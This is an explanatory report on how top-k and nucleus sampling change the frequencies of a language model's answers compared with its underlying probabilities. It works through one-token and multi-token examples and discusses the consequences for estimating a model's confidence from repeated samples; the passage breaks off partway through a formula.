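# How top-k and nucleus sampling change the frequencies of a language model's answers, and what this means for inferring its confidence

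## What are top-k and nucleus sampling, and why are they used?

Top-k sampling and nucleus sampling (often labeled "top-p") are two ways of generating text from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. At every step, the model computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Both methods remove the less probable candidates, which is called truncation, then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 and pick a candidate at random according to them. Developers adopted truncation because it kept long texts coherent, and it is now a standard option in the software that runs language models. It also changes how often each answer appears. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, a truncated sampler may produce "yes" in 80% of runs, or in all of them, so estimating the model's confidence from those runs would give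 the wrong number.

### From a prompt to a sampled answer

A language model works on tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which often has 50,000 entries or more. The user's text, the prompt, enters the network as a sequence of tokens. For every token in the vocabulary the network then outputs a score called a logit, which can be positive or negative, and a higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

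probability of token i = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a number that the user or the software sets. The exponential makes every value positive and preserves the order of the logits, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After the words "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At temperature T = 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. At T = 0.5 the distribution sharpens to 0.59, 0.32, 0.07 and 0.02, and at T = 10 it is almost flat, ranging from 0.27 to 0.23. Changing the temperature shifts probability between tokens but leaves every token with some chance of being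 sampled.

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) single out T = 1 as the natural candidate for a non-arbitrary setting, because it is typically the value used during training, when an algorithm adjusts the network until its predictions fit real text. The model probability, written P, is the probability at T = 1 before any deletion.

A language model generates an answer one token at a time. Given the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?", a random draw weighted by the model's probabilities might yield "David". The program appends "David" to the prompt, runs the model again, and might now draw "Fincher". It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the prompt and the earlier tokens. If the model assigned "David" a probability of 0.9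 and then "Fincher" 0.95, the text "David Fincher" would have a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Other texts, such as "It was Fincher", have the same meaning, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it.

Full sampling, the baseline for the rest of this report, draws every token at T = 1 without deleting any candidates. Over many independent runs, the share of runs that give a particular answer converges on the answer's model probability, P. Keeling and Street state this for one-token responses, and the product rule extends it to longer ones. An answer's sampled frequency, Q, is its long-run share under a given sampler, so Q equals P under full sampling. In a finite set of runs, the observed share will vary around that value. With P = 0.75, it typically differs from P by about 4 percentage points after a hundred runs and by about 0.4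 after ten thousand. More runs reduce this error but not the error that truncation introduces.

### The two rules

*Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) used top-k sampling to generate short stories, and later papers usually cite it for the method. At each step, the sampler chooses only among the k most probable tokens. The paper used a k of 10 and a story vocabulary of 104,960 words.

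Write S for the kept set, the tokens that survive the cut. Their total model probability is the retained mass, Z, and the sampler divides each surviving probability by it:

Z = Σ P(x), summed over the tokens x in S

Q(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in S, and Q(x) = 0 otherwise

The division is called renormalisation. It raises the probability of every surviving token by the same factor, 1/Z, so the ratio between any two surviving tokens' probabilities does not change within a single step.

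Nucleus sampling uses the same two formulas but keeps a different set of tokens. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, defined this set as the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold p. The sampler starts with the most probable token and goes down the sorted list, adding up probabilities, up to and including the token that brings the total to at least p.

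Both rules are easy to run on the textbook's four tokens:

| Token | P | Q under top-k, k = 2 | Q under nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Retained mass Z | 1 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

In the last column, the running total is 0.44, then 0.77, then 0.92. It passes 0.9 at "your", so the sampler keeps three tokens. Z is slightly above the threshold, as it generally is, because the sampler cannot keep a fraction of a token.

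Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether the model's distribution is flat or has a single peak, so Z can vary widely between steps. Under nucleus sampling, Z never drops below p, but the number of tokens kept can vary widely. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) reports that with OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, nucleus sampling leaves over ten thousand possible continuations for a document that opens with "The". When a document opens with "Donald", the second-largest GPT-2 model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 keeps only that continuation.

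Temperature and truncation are often used together, and their order can matter. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, points out that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because rescaling the logits doesn't change their order, while the tokens that nucleus sampling keeps depend on the probabilities themselves. In the four-token example with p = 0.9 and T = 0.5, a program that applies the temperature first reaches 0.59 + 0.32 = 0.91, stops there and deletes "your". A program that truncates first keeps "your", which still appears in about 7% of draws after the temperature step. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run open models on their own machines, truncates first by default.

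Like top-k and nucleus sampling, min-p and most later rules keep only the most probable tokens, according to *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026). Min-p keeps each token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. Locally typical sampling is an exception, and sometimes removes the most probable token.

### Why developers began to delete tokens

Full sampling follows the model's own probabilities, but the early papers rejected it because it produced bad text. Fan and colleagues had already found that beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation, produced common phrases and repetition. Full sampling instead introduced very unlikely words, and a model continues poorly from such mistakes because it hasn't seen them in training. Sampling from only the ten most probable candidates reduced that risk.

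Holtzman and colleagues measured the problem in GPT-2 Large. When they gave the model the opening of a mock news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, full sampling continued it with cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor who quotes them as saying "Lunch, marge". Another continuation, about stranded whales, contained the non-existent animal "umidauda". To compare methods, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each and calculated perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. A perplexity of 12 corresponds to choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step. Human text scored 12.38 and full sampling 22.73, so the sampled text was much less probable under the model than human writing. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 scored 13.13, close to human text. Top-k with k = 40 scored 6.88, which is too predictable compared with human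 text. Always taking the most probable token scored 1.50, and about 74% of the passages it produced got stuck in a loop.

Holtzman and colleagues also compared sampling methods using a combined score for quality and diversity that draws on human ratings. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and full sampling 0.67. When they first applied the score to truncated samplers, the results were near zero because these samplers give most tokens zero probability. They got usable values, including the 0.97, only by mixing 10% of the original distribution back in.

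A model that predicts text well can still generate text badly, partly because the risk of drawing an unlikely token accumulates over a passage. The tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable, but their combined probability can be noticeable. If it is 2% at every step, a 200-token passage has less than a 2% chance of avoiding the tail throughout (0.98 to the power of 200 is about 0.018). Once drawn, a bad token also stays in the context for every later step.

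Hewitt and colleagues offered an account of where the tail comes from. They describe the model's distribution as a mixture:

P(x) = λ · D(x) + (1 − λ) · U(x)

D is the true distribution of the next word, U is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. Training produces the second term because the penalty for an observed word is −log P, which is infinite if the model gave that word zero probability. Giving every word a little probability is therefore safer. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a smoothing share of 2% comes to four ten-millionths per token. This is harmless when the model scores existing text, but it damages the text the model writes. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this on a much older type of model, which predicts each word from the previous four. After they smoothed it with a uniform distribution, its output became incoherent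 as soon as one draw produced a word sequence it had not seen.

On this view, truncation is "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the set of words that are possible under D. The same account implies a criticism of nucleus sampling, which can delete tokens whose probability smoothing cannot plausibly explain. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a token with a probability of 4% is about two thousand times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution, yet nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 deletes it whenever the tokens ranked above it already reach the threshold. For example, after "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so the rule deletes both "was" and the possessive "'s". The mixture's proponents describe it as an idealised assumption, and nobody can observe D directly. But the example shows that truncation removes some probability estimates that smoothing doesn't explain along with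 the noise, and anyone trying to measure the model's confidence loses that data.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof of this intuition. It assumes that the model gives every token x a probability P(x) of at least e^(−δ) · D(x), where D(x) is the token's true probability. The true probabilities sum to 1, so the tokens with nonzero true probability must together receive at least e^(−δ) of the model's probability. That leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for any token whose true probability is zero. A sampler that removes every token with a model probability at or below a cut-off will therefore never produce such a token, provided the cut-off is at least 1 − e^(−δ).

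The guarantee requires either a high cut-off or a very accurate model. For δ = 0.05, the cut-off has to be about 0.049, which would delete many good words. A cut-off of 0.001 is safe only if the model never underestimates a token's probability by more than about 0.1%. Top-k and nucleus sampling set their cut-offs implicitly, and these vary with the context. When nucleus sampling keeps over ten thousand continuations, the least likely has a probability below 0.0001, and the theorem then requires an accuracy that no one has shown a model to have. Finlayson and colleagues note that any threshold discards some legitimate tokens, and that it is not entirely clear what the "true distribution" of a natural language is. They use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. The theorem explains how truncation can work in principle, but it doesn't show that the model had ruled out the answers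 that truncation deletes.

These arguments come from work on GPT-2 and open-ended prose. Newer evidence on questions with a checkable answer is mixed. Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, measured how often the next token of a reference solution was the model's first choice, its second choice and so on. For a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, at steps where the top token had a probability above 0.8, the first choice was right 90.7% of the time and the second 3.9%. Much of that drop was unavoidable, since all the lower ranks together could be right only 9.3% of the time. At the uncertain steps, which are more informative, even the first choice was often wrong, lower-ranked tokens were right less often still, and sampling randomly only at the most uncertain steps did not make a majority vote more accurate. Truncation did help the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct.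 On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, a majority vote over 32 samples was right 38.6% of the time without truncation, 41.9% with top-k and 43.6% with nucleus sampling.

La Rosa tested somewhat larger open models, most of them with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Six of the thirteen lost between 17 and 38 points on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mainly because their output degenerated before it reached an answer. In the fragile models that he also ran with truncation, every truncation sampler improved accuracy at 1.3. In models whose accuracy held steady, no truncation sampler clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, although the tests had only 50 questions each, too few to rule out a gain of up to 9. In one fragile model, Llama-3.1-8B, two of the newer truncation rules added about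 11 points even at 1.0. So for many current models, the original reason for truncating matters little on short, checkable questions at ordinary temperatures, and a researcher who wants undistorted frequencies from such a model may lose little accuracy by switching truncation off.

These frequencies matter in consistency-based estimation, where researchers ask a model the same question many times and use the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence. If 95 of 100 runs give the answer "David Fincher", the model's confidence in that answer is estimated at 95%. Researchers often treat this figure as the model's credence, its degree of belief in a proposition on a scale from 0 to 1. But Keeling and Street observe that a nucleus threshold close to 0 would all but guarantee agreement between the runs, whatever the model's probabilities were.

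## What happens to the frequency of a one-token answer?

If an answer is a single token, such as "Yes" or the letter "B", one draw decides it. A token outside the kept set S never appears, and a token inside it appears with frequency P/Z. Answers of several tokens are more complicated because they go through this step more than once. But even one step can turn a probability of 92% into a frequency of 100%, and it can make the less probable of two answers appear more often.

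### From P to Q in one step

Truncation is equivalent to discarding and redrawing. Imagine a program that draws from the model's full distribution and, whenever the draw falls outside S, throws it away and tries again. A kept token x comes up on the first try with probability P(x). With probability 1 − Z the program has to draw a second time, with probability (1 − Z)² a third time, and so on, which gives

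Q(x) = P(x) · (1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …) = P(x) / Z

So Q(x) is the conditional probability that the model produces x, given that it produces something in S. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes nucleus sampling as conditioning. With Z = 0.9, a token at 60% rises to 66.7% and a token at 6% rises to 6.7%, so their ratio stays at ten to one.

Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

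distance = ½ · Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|, summed over the whole vocabulary

The total variation distance also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, such as "the answer is yes, in whatever spelling". Truncation lowers the total probability of the deleted tokens from 1 − Z to 0 and raises that of the kept tokens from Z to 1. The absolute differences therefore add up to 2(1 − Z), and the distance is half of that, 1 − Z.

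The distance between the sampler and the model therefore equals the probability that the sampler removed, and the frequency of a one-token answer can't change by more than this distance, however many spellings the answer has. In the textbook example, top-k with k = 2 retains a mass of 0.77, so the distance is 0.23. Under nucleus sampling at T = 1, Z is at least p, so the frequency can change by at most 10 percentage points for p = 0.9 and 5 for p = 0.95, whereas top-k has no such cap.

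Khanbayov and Kurban prove a more general result for any two samplers that each keep only the most probable tokens. If the narrower sampler retains mass Z₁ and the wider one retains Z₂, the distance between them is 1 − Z₁/Z₂. In the textbook example, the distance between top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 is 1 − 0.77/0.92, or about 0.16. Two research groups could therefore give the same model the same prompt, and the group using top-k would never see "your" as the next word, while the group using nucleus sampling would see it in about 16% of runs.

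### The jump to certainty

Suppose a question has only two possible replies, "yes" and "no", and the nucleus threshold is 0.9. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.88, that token alone doesn't reach the threshold, so the sampler also keeps "no". The kept probabilities sum to 1 (Z = 1), and "yes" appears in 88% of runs. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.92, that token alone reaches the threshold, so the sampler removes "no" and "yes" appears in every run.

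| Model's P for "yes" | Q at p = 0.9 | Q at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.88 | 88% | 88% |
| 0.92 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.96 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 100% | 100% |

When a question has two possible answers, nucleus sampling returns the more likely one at exactly the model's probability if that probability is below p, and every time if it is p or higher. At p = 0.9, a frequency of 93% or 97% can therefore occur only by chance in a finite set of runs. A model that gives "yes" nine times the probability of "no" produces the same samples as one that gives it 999 times the probability, because both always answer "yes". A "yes" with a probability of 10% or less never appears.

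Truncation removes "no" entirely whether the model gives its top answer 92% or 99.9%, so a researcher can't tell from the samples whether the model gave "no" any probability. This happens even though the total variation distance is only 0.08 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

Real models also give some probability to tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". Suppose "yes" has 0.88, "no" has 0.07, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.05. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps only the two answers, with Z = 0.95, and "yes" rises to 92.6%. A researcher who used full sampling and then discarded every other reply would also find 0.88/0.95 = 92.6%. In a single step, removing the irrelevant tokens doesn't change the relative frequencies of the real answers, as long as all of those answers are kept.

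Confidence above 90% is common in some settings, even when nothing justifies it. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked small open models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computed the probability of each integer directly from the models' outputs, rather than by counting sampled replies. An even spread would give every integer 3.3%. In nine of the ten most concentrated cases, a single integer held more than 90% of the probability. In one of these, Qwen3-4B gave 17 a probability of 0.919 under its ordinary chat format. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, it would answer 17 every time, and the other numbers, which together make up about 8% of its answers without truncation, would never appear.

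### Four options

With more than two options, the sampler can distort the frequencies without making any one answer certain. Suppose a model gives the four options of a multiple-choice question the probabilities 0.55, 0.33, 0.08 and 0.04. The running totals are 0.55, 0.88, 0.96 and 1.

| Option | P | Q at p = 0.85 | Q at p = 0.9 | Q at p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 62.5% | 57.3% | 55% |
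| B | 0.33 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 33% |
| C | 0.08 | 0% | 8.3% | 8% |
| D | 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Retained mass Z | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |

At p = 0.85, the sampler keeps only the first two options, and A gains 7.5 points. At p = 0.9, those two fall just short of the threshold, so the sampler also keeps C, and A gains only 2.3 points. Raising p to 0.95 changes nothing further, because the three options together hold 0.96. The frequencies change in steps as p changes, so a small change in p, such as from 0.87 to 0.89, can have a large effect while a larger change has none.

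Truncation can understate or overstate a minor answer. Option C vanishes at p = 0.85, but at p = 0.9 it appears slightly more often than it should. A one-token answer that survives truncation is always overstated. The ratio of A to B is more dependable, since it is 5 to 3 in every column. We can therefore infer how much the model prefers A to B from any of these samplers, but the model's actual confidence in A could be 55% or 62.5%.

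### When an answer has many wordings

So far each answer has corresponded to one token, but often several different tokens can express the same answer. "Yes", "yes" and "Sure" may all mean agreement. Many vocabularies have separate tokens for "17" with and without a space in front of it, and Ansari had to add their probabilities together, because counting only one gives a plausible but wrong figure. When he asked Qwen3-0.6B for a number, the model had about a 41% chance of opening its reply with "Sure", a 19% chance of opening with "Let" and a 7% chance of opening with "I".

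The sampler ranks tokens, and it has no information about which of them mean the same thing. An answer that is spread over many weak tokens can therefore lose most of its wordings while a rival with one strong token loses nothing. For an answer with several wordings, the one-step map becomes

Q(answer) = (probability of its kept wordings) / Z

Its frequency rises if the share of its own probability that survives is greater than Z, and falls if that share is smaller.

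Suppose answer A has a probability of 0.40, all on one token, and answer B has 0.60, split among twelve tokens of 0.05 each. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps A's token and four of B's, which have a total probability of 0.60. A therefore appears in 0.40/0.60 ≈ 67% of runs, even though B is more probable under the model.

| Sampler | B's wordings kept | Z | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling | 12 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
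| Top-k, k = 5 | 4 | 0.60 | 67% | 33% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 57% | 43% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 44% | 56% |

Two of these samplers reverse the model's preference. A researcher who took a majority vote over a thousand runs with k = 5 would report A, and the result would appear well supported. Both samplers preserve the ratio between any two surviving tokens, so A's token is still eight times as frequent as each remaining token of B, but they remove enough of B's tokens that A becomes the more frequent answer.

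The example is deliberately severe, and such reversals have a limit. A can overtake B only if B loses more probability than its lead, and B cannot lose more than the 1 − Z that the sampler deletes in total. Any lead of more than 1 − Z therefore survives. Nucleus sampling at T = 1 deletes at most 1 − p, so it preserves any lead of more than 10 points at p = 0.9, which is why B is still ahead in the last row of the table. Smaller leads can be reversed. If A has 0.47 on one token and B has 0.53 over 53 tokens of 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 deletes ten of B's wordings, and A leads by 52% to 48%. Top-k sets no minimum for Z, so a small k can overturn a much larger lead.

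Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split the probability of a single answer, so the most probable string may not belong to the most probable answer. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives the example of a question whose correct option is "whirlpool bath". Synonyms outside the list of options take probability from it, and the model's prediction becomes "puddle". According to the paper, this can't happen when the total probability of strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two options. The limit on reversals by truncation has the same form, with the deleted probability in place of the probability outside the list.

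Full sampling avoids this competition, as long as whoever counts the replies recognises all the wordings of an answer. Truncation partly brings the problem back. At k = 1, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the problem returns fully and A appears in 100% of runs.

### Temperature before or after the cut

Temperature changes frequencies too. When a question has two possible answers, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 85%, the odds of "yes" are 5.67 to 1. At T = 0.6 these become 5.67^(1/0.6), or about 18 to 1, and "yes" appears in about 95% of runs.

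With the same model and settings, the order of temperature and nucleus sampling can change how often an answer appears. If temperature is applied first, "yes" has a probability of 95% when the sampler makes a nucleus cut at p = 0.9. That is above the threshold, so the sampler removes "no" and the frequency of "yes" becomes 100%. If the cut comes first, "yes" has a probability of only 85%, so the sampler keeps both answers, and temperature then raises "yes" to 95%.

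| P for "yes" | T | Temperature alone | Temperature, then cut at 0.9 | Cut at 0.9, then temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.6 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 1.5 | 84% | 84% | 100% |

At high temperatures, the order has the opposite effect (second row). Applying the temperature first lowers "yes" from 92% to 84%, below the threshold, so "no" remains a possible answer. Truncating first removes "no", and its probability then stays at zero whatever the temperature.

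When the temperature comes first, the threshold in effect moves. The model confidence at which a two-way answer turns into certainty is

pᵀ / (pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ)

When p = 0.9 and temperature is applied before the cut, every sample at T = 0.6 will be "yes" if the model gave "yes" a probability of 79% or more before temperature was applied. At T = 1.5, this threshold is 96%. If the cut comes first, the threshold is 90% at any temperature.

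With top-k, the final frequencies are the same whether temperature is applied before or after the cut. With nucleus sampling, the difference can be very large in long texts. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, logged the number of tokens kept at each step while ten open models wrote long passages. With temperature applied first and p = 0.9, nucleus sampling kept a median of 2 tokens at T = 1 and about 90,000 at T = 2. Top-k with k = 50 stayed at about 50. At one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, applying temperature first enlarged the nucleus from 4 tokens to 51,845, out of a vocabulary of about 128,000, whereas cutting first would have kept it at 4.

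These are extreme temperatures for a question with a short answer, and at ordinary ones the order seems to matter little for accuracy. La Rosa ran nucleus sampling and min-p in both orders, and accuracy differed by at most 4 points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. But average accuracy can hide changes in frequency. In the 85% example, making the cut last raises accuracy on that question from 95% to 100% if "yes" is correct, and lowers it from 5% to 0% if "yes" is wrong. Over a whole test, these changes can offset each other even though apparent confidence rises on every such question.

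A low temperature can also change which answer leads, even when no tokens are removed. In the example with twelve wordings, A's token is eight times as probable as each of B's. At T = 0.6 it becomes 32 times as probable, and A appears in 73% of runs. Any temperature below about 0.84 puts A ahead of B. La Rosa found that the usual defaults lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so many of them would put A ahead in this example even without truncation. At T = 0.6, adding a nucleus cut at p = 0.9 raises A's share from 73% to 80% if the cut comes after temperature scaling, or to 76% if it comes before.

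### Peaked and flat distributions

Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced nucleus sampling, argued that it improves on top-k because no fixed k suits the shape of the distribution in every context. A small k removes good words when tens or hundreds would be reasonable, and a large k keeps bad ones when one or two words hold most of the probability. Renormalisation then makes those bad words more likely than they were before truncation.

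*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of k being too large and too small. After "2 + 2 =", the token "4" has 99% of the probability. The guide calls top-k with k = 50 wasteful here because it considers 49 wrong answers, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 correctly picks only "4". After "I enjoy eating", many foods are plausible, and the guide calls k = 5 too restrictive.

For measuring confidence, however, top-k sampling is better on the first example, because it keeps the 49 wrong answers and so "4" appears in about 99% of runs instead of 100%. If those answers together hold 0.9 of the remaining percentage point, Z is 0.999 and "4" appears in 99.1% of runs. Nucleus sampling is much better on the flat distribution, which the table simplifies to 200 foods with 0.5% each.

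| Distribution | Top-k, k = 50 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaked: one token at 99% | 99.1% (distance 0.001) | 100% (distance 0.01) |
| Flat: 200 tokens at 0.5% each | 50 tokens at 2% each (distance 0.75) | 180 tokens at 0.56% each (distance 0.10) |

Top-k sampling barely changes the frequency of a one-token answer when fewer than k tokens are plausible. A yes/no question or a four-option test usually has fewer than 40 plausible tokens, even if each answer can be spelled a few ways, so a k of 40 or 50 is large enough. Questions with many possible answers, such as a surname or a number from 1 to 100, can have more plausible tokens than k. If each of those numbers is a single token, k = 40 removes at least 60 of them.

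Nucleus sampling leaves the frequencies unchanged only if every option is needed to reach the threshold p. When the options hold all the probability and have one token each, the least likely option must therefore have more than 1 − p. For a yes/no question at p = 0.9, both answers need more than 10%. With four options, all four need more than 10%, which rules out most questions on which the model has a clear favourite. Ten options can't all have more than 10%. Even if the model gives each of them exactly 10%, the first nine reach the threshold, and the sampler removes the tenth only because it is last in the list.

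Ansari asked models for random integers and compared the distributions with and without a nucleus cut at p = 0.95, at T = 1, for 49 combinations of model and prompt format. The cut moved the distribution further from an even spread by a median of 0.035 in total variation distance, and by 0.082 at most. The most likely integer's probability typically grew by a factor of 1.04, which agrees well with the one-step map's maximum of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. In a few cases the distribution moved by more than the one-step limit of 0.05. The shift can exceed that limit because some integers take more than one token and because he counted only replies that were valid integers. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and a random number is an unusual request, so the figures may not carry over to factual questions.

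The same cut had a far larger effect in one case, raising the probability of Qwen3-0.6B's most likely integer from 0.579 to 0.799 at T = 0.7 and reducing the number of possible integers from 30 to 5. On a second machine with different hardware and number format, the probability without truncation was almost the same (0.581), but the cut raised it only to 0.683 and left 11 integers. Ansari attributes the discrepancy to rounding, because a tiny difference in probability near the threshold determines whether a token is kept.

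The way the replies were counted also helps explain the size of the jump. Without truncation, only about 15% of this model's replies at that setting were bare integers, and the percentages refer to those alone. A cut that deletes at most 5% of all replies in one step can therefore remove up to a third of the bare integers. The cap of 1 − p applies to all replies, so a researcher who discards most of them as invalid has to divide the cap by the share that remains.

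## What happens when an answer is many tokens long?

When an answer takes several tokens, the sampler truncates and rescales at each one, and the effects multiply. How often a text appears then depends on both its probability and how uncertain the model was at each step. After a few hundred tokens, truncation can rule out nearly all the texts the model would have written under full sampling, yet the share of correct answers on a test may hardly change.

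### One division per token

At each step the sampler divides the chosen token's probability by that step's retained mass, just as it does for a one-token answer. If all of a text's tokens survive, its sampled frequency is therefore

Q(text) = P(text) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, including the one that ends the text, and each Z depends on the tokens before it in that text. If any token falls outside the kept set, Q is zero.

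Z is never larger than 1, so no surviving text becomes rarer, but the frequencies of some texts increase far more than others. When a few tokens have most of the probability at a step, the kept set holds nearly all of it and the division changes little. When the probability is spread over many tokens, the k tokens that top-k keeps may hold only half of it, and the division then doubles the frequency of every surviving text that includes that step. Suppose the model gives two 20-token texts the same probability, but Z is 0.98 at every step of the first and 0.9 at every step of the second. Dividing by Z at each step multiplies the first text's frequency by 1.5 and the second's by 8.2, so the second appears about five and a half times as often.

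Kempton and Burrell (2025) named this effect in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* and illustrated it with the opening "The cat sat on". Their imaginary model gives "the" a probability of 0.3 and "a" a probability of 0.1 as the next word. The sampler keeps only these two, so Z is 0.4. After each word it again keeps two continuations, which together hold 80% of the probability after "the" but only 20% after "a".

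| Continuation | P | Product of the Zs | Q | Q if whole texts are rescaled at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" + likelier word | 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 56.3% | 69.2% |
| "the" + other word | 0.06 | 0.32 | 18.8% | 23.1% |
| "a fence" | 0.01 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| "a" + other word | 0.01 | 0.08 | 12.5% | 3.8% |

The text "a fence" has a probability of 1% under the model, but it turns up in one sample out of eight. Its odds against the likeliest text are 1:18 under the model and 1:4.5 under the sampler. The first step doesn't change these odds, because all four texts share the same Z of 0.4. The second step makes them four times higher, because Z is 0.8 on the path to the likeliest text and 0.2 on the path to "a fence".

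In the full distribution, 10% of texts begin with "a", and four-fifths of those continue with a word that the sampler deletes. The sampler deletes those words only after it has written "a", which it cannot undo, so the two remaining continuations get the entire share of texts that begin with "a".

### Rescaling each step or the whole text

The last column of the table shows an alternative called global normalisation. The four surviving texts have a total probability of 0.26, and dividing each text's probability by 0.26 makes them sum to 1 without changing the odds between them. The usual method, which divides at every step, is called local normalisation. The local normalisation distortion of a text is its frequency under the local method divided by its frequency under the global one. For "a fence" that is 12.5/3.8, or about 3.3.

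The two methods differ in what they redo when the model draws a deleted token. To sample with global normalisation, Kempton and Burrell draw a complete text from the model without truncation, check whether every token was in the kept set, and start again from the beginning if one was not. Ordinary truncation is equivalent to redrawing only that token and keeping everything before it. The global method serves as a standard of comparison. It is far too slow for everyday use, since it would throw away 74 of every 100 texts in the example, and nearly all of them if the texts were longer.

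The global method isn't always closer to the model's probabilities, however. It preserves the odds between complete surviving texts, but it can distort the odds between their first words. The model gives "the" three times the probability of "a". Local normalisation preserves this ratio, so 75% of samples begin with "the" and 25% with "a". Global normalisation changes the ratio to 12 to 1, because truncation at the next step removes so much of the probability of texts that begin with "a".

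The position of the answer in the reply matters when a researcher counts answers. If a chatbot says "Yes" or "No" first and then explains, ordinary truncation of the explanation doesn't affect how often "Yes" appears, and the one-token formula gives its frequency however long the reply is. If the chatbot reasons first and answers at the end, truncation at any token up to and including the answer can change how often that answer appears.

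Local rescaling also affects which text is sampled most often. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) classes top-k and nucleus sampling as local decoding methods and notes that such methods generally do not sample the most probable whole texts. The simplest case is top-k with k = 1. Suppose the model gives one first token a probability of 0.6 and its most probable continuation 0.3, and gives another first token 0.4 and its most probable continuation 0.9. The sampler always produces the first text, although the model gives it a probability of only 0.18, compared with 0.36 for the second.

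With larger kept sets, too, a less probable text can appear more often than a more probable one. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, built a language of four symbols in which the model gives "ab" a higher probability than "ba", but top-k sampling with k = 2 produces "ba" more often. The same would happen in the cat example if the less likely continuation of "the" had a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.06. It would appear in 10.7% of samples and "a fence" in 12.5%, even though the model gives it three times the probability of "a fence".

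Gareev and colleagues also proved how far apart the two methods' distributions can get as texts grow longer. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio of a text's probability under one distribution to its probability under the other, with texts drawn from the first. A divergence of 0 means the distributions are identical.

Their first theorem states that for some language models this divergence grows at least in proportion to the maximum length. One model in the proof writes the single symbol "a" and stops with probability x. Otherwise it writes "b" and fills the remaining length with symbols chosen uniformly at random. Suppose x is one half and top-k keeps half of the alphabet. Under local normalisation, half of the samples are long texts, as under the model. Under global normalisation, each random step halves the fraction of long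 texts that survive, so after ten steps they make up only about 0.1% of the samples. Local normalisation inflates the probability of each surviving long text by a factor of 2 at every random step, so the inflation compounds with length.

The second theorem sets an upper limit on the divergence:

divergence ≤ T · log(1/p_min)

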